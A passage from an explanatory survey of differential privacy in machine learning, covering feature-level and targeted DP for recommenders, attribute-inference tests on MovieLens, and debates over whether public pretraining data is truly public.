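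Chrome's design also applied randomized response to the 12-bit signal, which can take 4,096 values. The signal was wrong 1% of the time, which gives an ε of about 12.9. At ε = 3, the correct value would be reported about 0.5% of the time. Randomized response is therefore workable for yes-or-no labels but nearly useless for detailed features, which is a good reason to protect those with DP-SGD instead.

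Known features can still be sensitive. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines feature differential privacy, a general guarantee that leaves any chosen part of a record unprotected. The guarantee limits how much the model helps an attacker guess the protected part. With δ = 0, the chance of a correct guess can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. But the guarantee doesn't limit membership inference, so the model may reveal that a particular person saw an ad on a particular page. This is sensitive if the page was a forum about an illness, for example, even though the page is an unprotected feature.

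Leaving features unprotected also complicates privacy accounting. DP-SGD needs less noise when batches are random and secret, but a batch's unprotected features can reveal who was in it. Mahloujifar and colleagues solve this by splitting the loss into a public and a private part and drawing a separate batch for each. On a sample of 40,000 Criteo examples, training on the unprotected features first and then running ordinary DP-SGD worked better than the split loss. On the shopping dataset Purchase100, the split loss reached 46.8% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 24.6% for the simpler method.

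Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that protecting fewer features can improve privacy in practice, because a company that can't accept the accuracy loss of protecting all of them may choose a very large ε. Protecting only purchases and browsing history at ε = 1 could then be better for users than protecting everything at ε = 50, provided the company has correctly classified which features are sensitive.

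### Protecting only part of a user's history

Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, protect only the ratings that most strongly suggest a user's gender or age. They don't use DP-SGD. The noise goes into the ratings before training:

1. Score how strongly each item indicates the attribute. If 40% of women and 10% of men have rated a film, its score is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75.
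2. For each user, leave a share β of the ratings unprotected and select the rest, starting with those most typical of the user's own group.
3. Keep each selected rating with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Otherwise, replace it with a random rating of a random item that the user hasn't rated.
4. Train the recommender on the result.

The recommender combines matrix factorization with meta-learning, in which a second network uses patterns shared by all users to generate each user's parameters. On MovieLens-1M, randomizing all ratings at ε = 0.1 raised the average rating error by 10.4%, compared with 10.8% without meta-learning. Meta-learning made the model more accurate overall but hardly more robust to this noise. Results on a dataset of book ratings were erratic. The error fell by 37% at ε = 2 and rose by 28% at ε = 0.1.

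To test privacy, Müllner and colleagues trained a network to guess gender from the rating histories. Averaged over both genders, it was right 74.3% of the time on the original MovieLens data and 71.8% when all ratings were randomized at ε = 0.1. The network was least accurate at β = 0.3, which left 30% of each history unchanged. At that setting, all the ratings typical of the user's gender had been randomized, and randomizing the rest made the histories more typical again. Using gender stereotypes to choose which ratings to randomize reduced recommendation accuracy no more than choosing them at random.

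The attack may remain so successful because the randomization protects less than its ε suggests. At ε = 0.1, a film that the user rated has about a 52% chance of staying in the history. For a typical user with 165 ratings, all of them randomized, a given unrated film has only about a 2% chance of appearing. The first probability is roughly 24 times the second, but ε = 0.1 should allow a ratio of at most 1.1. To meet that limit, randomized response over thousands of films would have to discard nearly every real rating.

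Moreover, at β = 0.3, 30% of each user's history goes into training unprotected. Ratings that reveal little about gender may still reveal a person's religion or health. The method also requires each user's gender to select which data to protect, which Müllner and colleagues acknowledge as a further risk.

### Whether public data is really public

Public data can also improve a private model through pretraining. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the usual approach of training a large model on public data and then fine-tuning it privately on sensitive data. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites an image classifier that reached 39% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 without pretraining, and another that reached 87% at ε = 1 after pretraining on four billion web images.

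Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to calling such models private. The language model GPT-2, when prompted with one man's name, can output his phone number, which he had posted online for another purpose. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1, the model might still reveal the number. The guarantee would hold, but only for the messages. They fear that such cases could erode trust in differential privacy, even where it protects all the data.

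Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause further harm by spreading public personal information far beyond its original context, much as a person can by collecting scattered details and publishing them together. They are answering the view that the harm occurred when the information went online, before anyone trained a model. Companies could explain more clearly what the privacy guarantee covers, but people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and dividing data into two classes would make it harder.

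*Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) calls a dataset public if computing on it uses none of the privacy budget of any fixed private dataset. This definition settles how to account for privacy loss, but not the wider dispute, because it doesn't address whether the people in the public data agreed to this use.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the gains carry over to sensitive tasks, because standard tests use private data that closely resembles the public data. For example, all ten classes in the image dataset CIFAR-10 also occur in ImageNet. A later version of their paper cites some evidence against this worry. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) came close to non-private accuracy on chest X-rays after public pretraining, although they did not test private training from scratch. For tables of records, such as click logs, *Do You Really Need Public Data?* finds that suitable public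 samples are rare. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully selected data, asking for consent, or making the pretraining differentially private.

Item catalogues largely avoid these objections. A studio publishes a cast list because it wants people to use it, and the list contains no information about viewers. It also describes the same films that appear in the private ratings, so the public data is relevant. The public ratings in the DP-CMF experiments are harder to defend, since they came from ordinary MovieLens users. Tramèr and colleagues name the similar Netflix Prize ratings as an example of sensitive data on which researchers could test private learning. Wikidata features gave a higher overall error than the public ratings, but they didn't require anyone to give up their privacy. Some catalogues do contain personal data, such as the profiles on a dating site or people's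 listings on a second-hand marketplace.
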